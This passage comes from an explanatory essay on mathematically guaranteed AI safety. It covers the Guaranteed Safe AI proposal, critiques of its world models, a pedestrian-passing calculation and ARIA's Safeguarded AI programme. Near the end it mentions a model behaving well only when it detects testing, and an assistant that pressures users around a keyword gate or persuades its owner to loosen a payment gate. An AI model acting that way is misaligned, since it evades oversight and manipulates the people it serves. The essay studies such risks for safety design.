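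The construction also needs an acceptable output for every input, but a car that is already too close to a wall has none. The judge must also consider the whole history, because two payments of 60 may each be acceptable when making both is not. Melo and colleagues recognize that a judge defined for one output of a language model guarantees nothing about an agent that calls the model in a loop.

They also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs have a limited size. Consider a program that receives a whole number n, runs X for n steps, and returns 1 if X has finished and 0 otherwise. This program always halts. It returns 0 for every n exactly when X never finishes, so deciding whether it always returns 0 would again solve the halting problem. If each input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. But even a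 colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so the test would never finish in practice.

### World model, specification and verifier

Judging whether an output is harmful requires knowing what effects it would have in the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues make this knowledge a separate part of the system. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components, and they rank possible versions of each by how much safety that version would provide.

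| Component | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What could happen after each output | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Which outcomes are acceptable | Plain language that another AI system interprets | A formal statement of everything people might want |
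| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The specification may be an invariant, a limit on the probability of harm or even a hyperproperty. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. For example, a system that manages a power grid could submit a plan, and the verifier would try to prove that the plan would not overload any line in the world model.

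The guarantee is about the world model, so its value depends on how well the model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. The value of ε has to come from comparing the model with the world, because the verifier cannot supply it.

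### Objections about the physical world

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for proofs to cover it. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

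Living things are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would require a system that designs DNA sequences to prove that each sequence's risk of harm is below a limit. Dickson replies that a precise prediction would require simulating years of a virus's activity inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation Dickson describes would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and a map of just one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also considers such modelling far beyond current biology.

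Defenders accuse Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than they made. Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says he meant a DNA synthesizer that produces only sequences approved by a biosafety board. This is an ordinary gate with an approved list, and the board has to make the biological judgments. But the position paper also gives the more ambitious system as an example, so Dickson is criticizing a claim that the paper does make.

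Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general reply. The model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will, which makes it a sound over-approximation. For example, a model that keeps the temperature below 50 degrees in every possible behaviour can be correct without giving the exact temperature. If the system's actual behaviour is among those in the model, and all of those are safe, then the actual behaviour is safe too. The starting state can also be a range, so nobody has to measure it exactly.

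Ammann proposes checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, so the test does not require simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

The reply's logic is sound, and shields and barrier filters already rely on it. Designers of those systems had to bound only a few quantities, such as the inflow to a tank or the push on a vehicle. In a complicated environment, the bounds may have to be so wide that no useful action passes the check.

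### A car that has to pass a pedestrian

People are especially hard to represent in a world model because nobody can predict them precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. The result depends heavily on the size of the set.

Suppose a car 4 metres long travels at a steady speed of v metres per second and brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared. A pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from its path and may step out at any moment. Let t be the shortest time, in seconds, in which the model allows the pedestrian to reach the car's path. The car has two ways to avoid a collision:

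- It can stop in time if the pedestrian is at least v²/10 metres ahead.
- It can get past in time if the pedestrian is at most vt − 4 metres ahead.

To drive past safely, the car must always have at least one of these options. This requires

vt − 4 ≥ v²/10

| Fastest pedestrian in the model | t | Speeds at which the car may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.5 s | None |
| 1 m/s | 1.5 s | About 3.5 to 11.5 m/s |
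| 0.5 m/s | 3 s | About 1.4 to 28.6 m/s |

If the model allows for people who run, the car can never pass this pedestrian at a steady speed, so it has to stop and wait. Limiting the pedestrian's speed in the model to 1 m/s lets the car pass at up to about 41 km/h, but the proof then doesn't cover anyone who moves faster than a slow walk.

Human drivers pass pedestrians because very few people suddenly run into the road. Guaranteed Safe AI can also rely on this, since its specification may limit the probability of a collision instead of forbidding every possible one. But estimating how often people run out requires observing them, so the guarantee depends on future pedestrians behaving like those in the data.

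Manipulation is harder to bound. In a comment on Ammann's post, one reader asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggests assuming that an AI system cannot manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information. Ammann describes a way to enforce such a limit for some tasks. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

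A limit of 10 bits would let an assistant choose among 1,024 prepared replies, which is not enough to write an ordinary email. Nobody knows what limit is safe. Ammann accepts that Guaranteed Safe AI does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for areas that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good world models must be possible, because any AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must have one. But a model that is good enough for planning may not be good enough for a safety proof, because a plan needs only one route to success and a proof has to cover every way that things could go wrong.

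### The Safeguarded AI programme

One commenter on Ammann's post called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another replied that the position paper was less than a year old. Since 2024, the British research agency ARIA has been funding an attempt at such a demonstration through the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann now directs.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gates. Its plans have changed considerably:

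- In November 2025, it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.
- It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.
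- It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan of May 2026, describes timely international agreement on verified gates as less likely than before and focuses on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on Android phones and systems that contain AI agents. A separate team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now developing applications with industrial partners. The page describes no finished system that operates under a safety guarantee. The plan's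 main evidence that verified software can resist attackers comes from HACMS, an earlier American programme whose systems included a helicopter running verified components.

ARIA attributes the move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better defences, so the move does not show that physical modelling failed. But the programme's new problems are most like the payment gate, because the relevant state is inside a computer. Solving them would be valuable but would do little to answer Dickson's objection. The smaller projects on physical systems that ARIA had already funded bear on it more directly, and they will run to completion.

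The programme also relies on behavioural evidence. AI systems will help write the models and specifications, and a proof checker cannot catch omissions in them. Ammann writes that the programme's gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable these systems are.

### The case for training and testing

People can often recognize a lie or a manipulative message without being able to define one. Their judgements are enough to train a model and test it on new examples. A formal rule that replaces those judgements may do worse. If a gate blocks messages that contain "act now" or "last chance", an assistant can pressure the user in other words, and the proof about the gate remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

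Testing can also measure goals that nobody can state formally. For example, reviewers can estimate how often an assistant sends manipulative messages if they recognize manipulation when they read it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such evidence too weak for highly capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive model could also behave well only when it detects a test, as assistant C did. Dalrymple and colleagues still recommend using tests and proofs together.

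The structural guarantee can depend on the assistant's honesty. The owner of the payment account is allowed to loosen the gate's policy or to pay someone from another account. An assistant that persuades the owner to do either has bypassed the gate without breaking any of its rules. No proof about the gate can rule this out, so the owner's protection depends on how the assistant was trained and tested, and on the owner's judgement.
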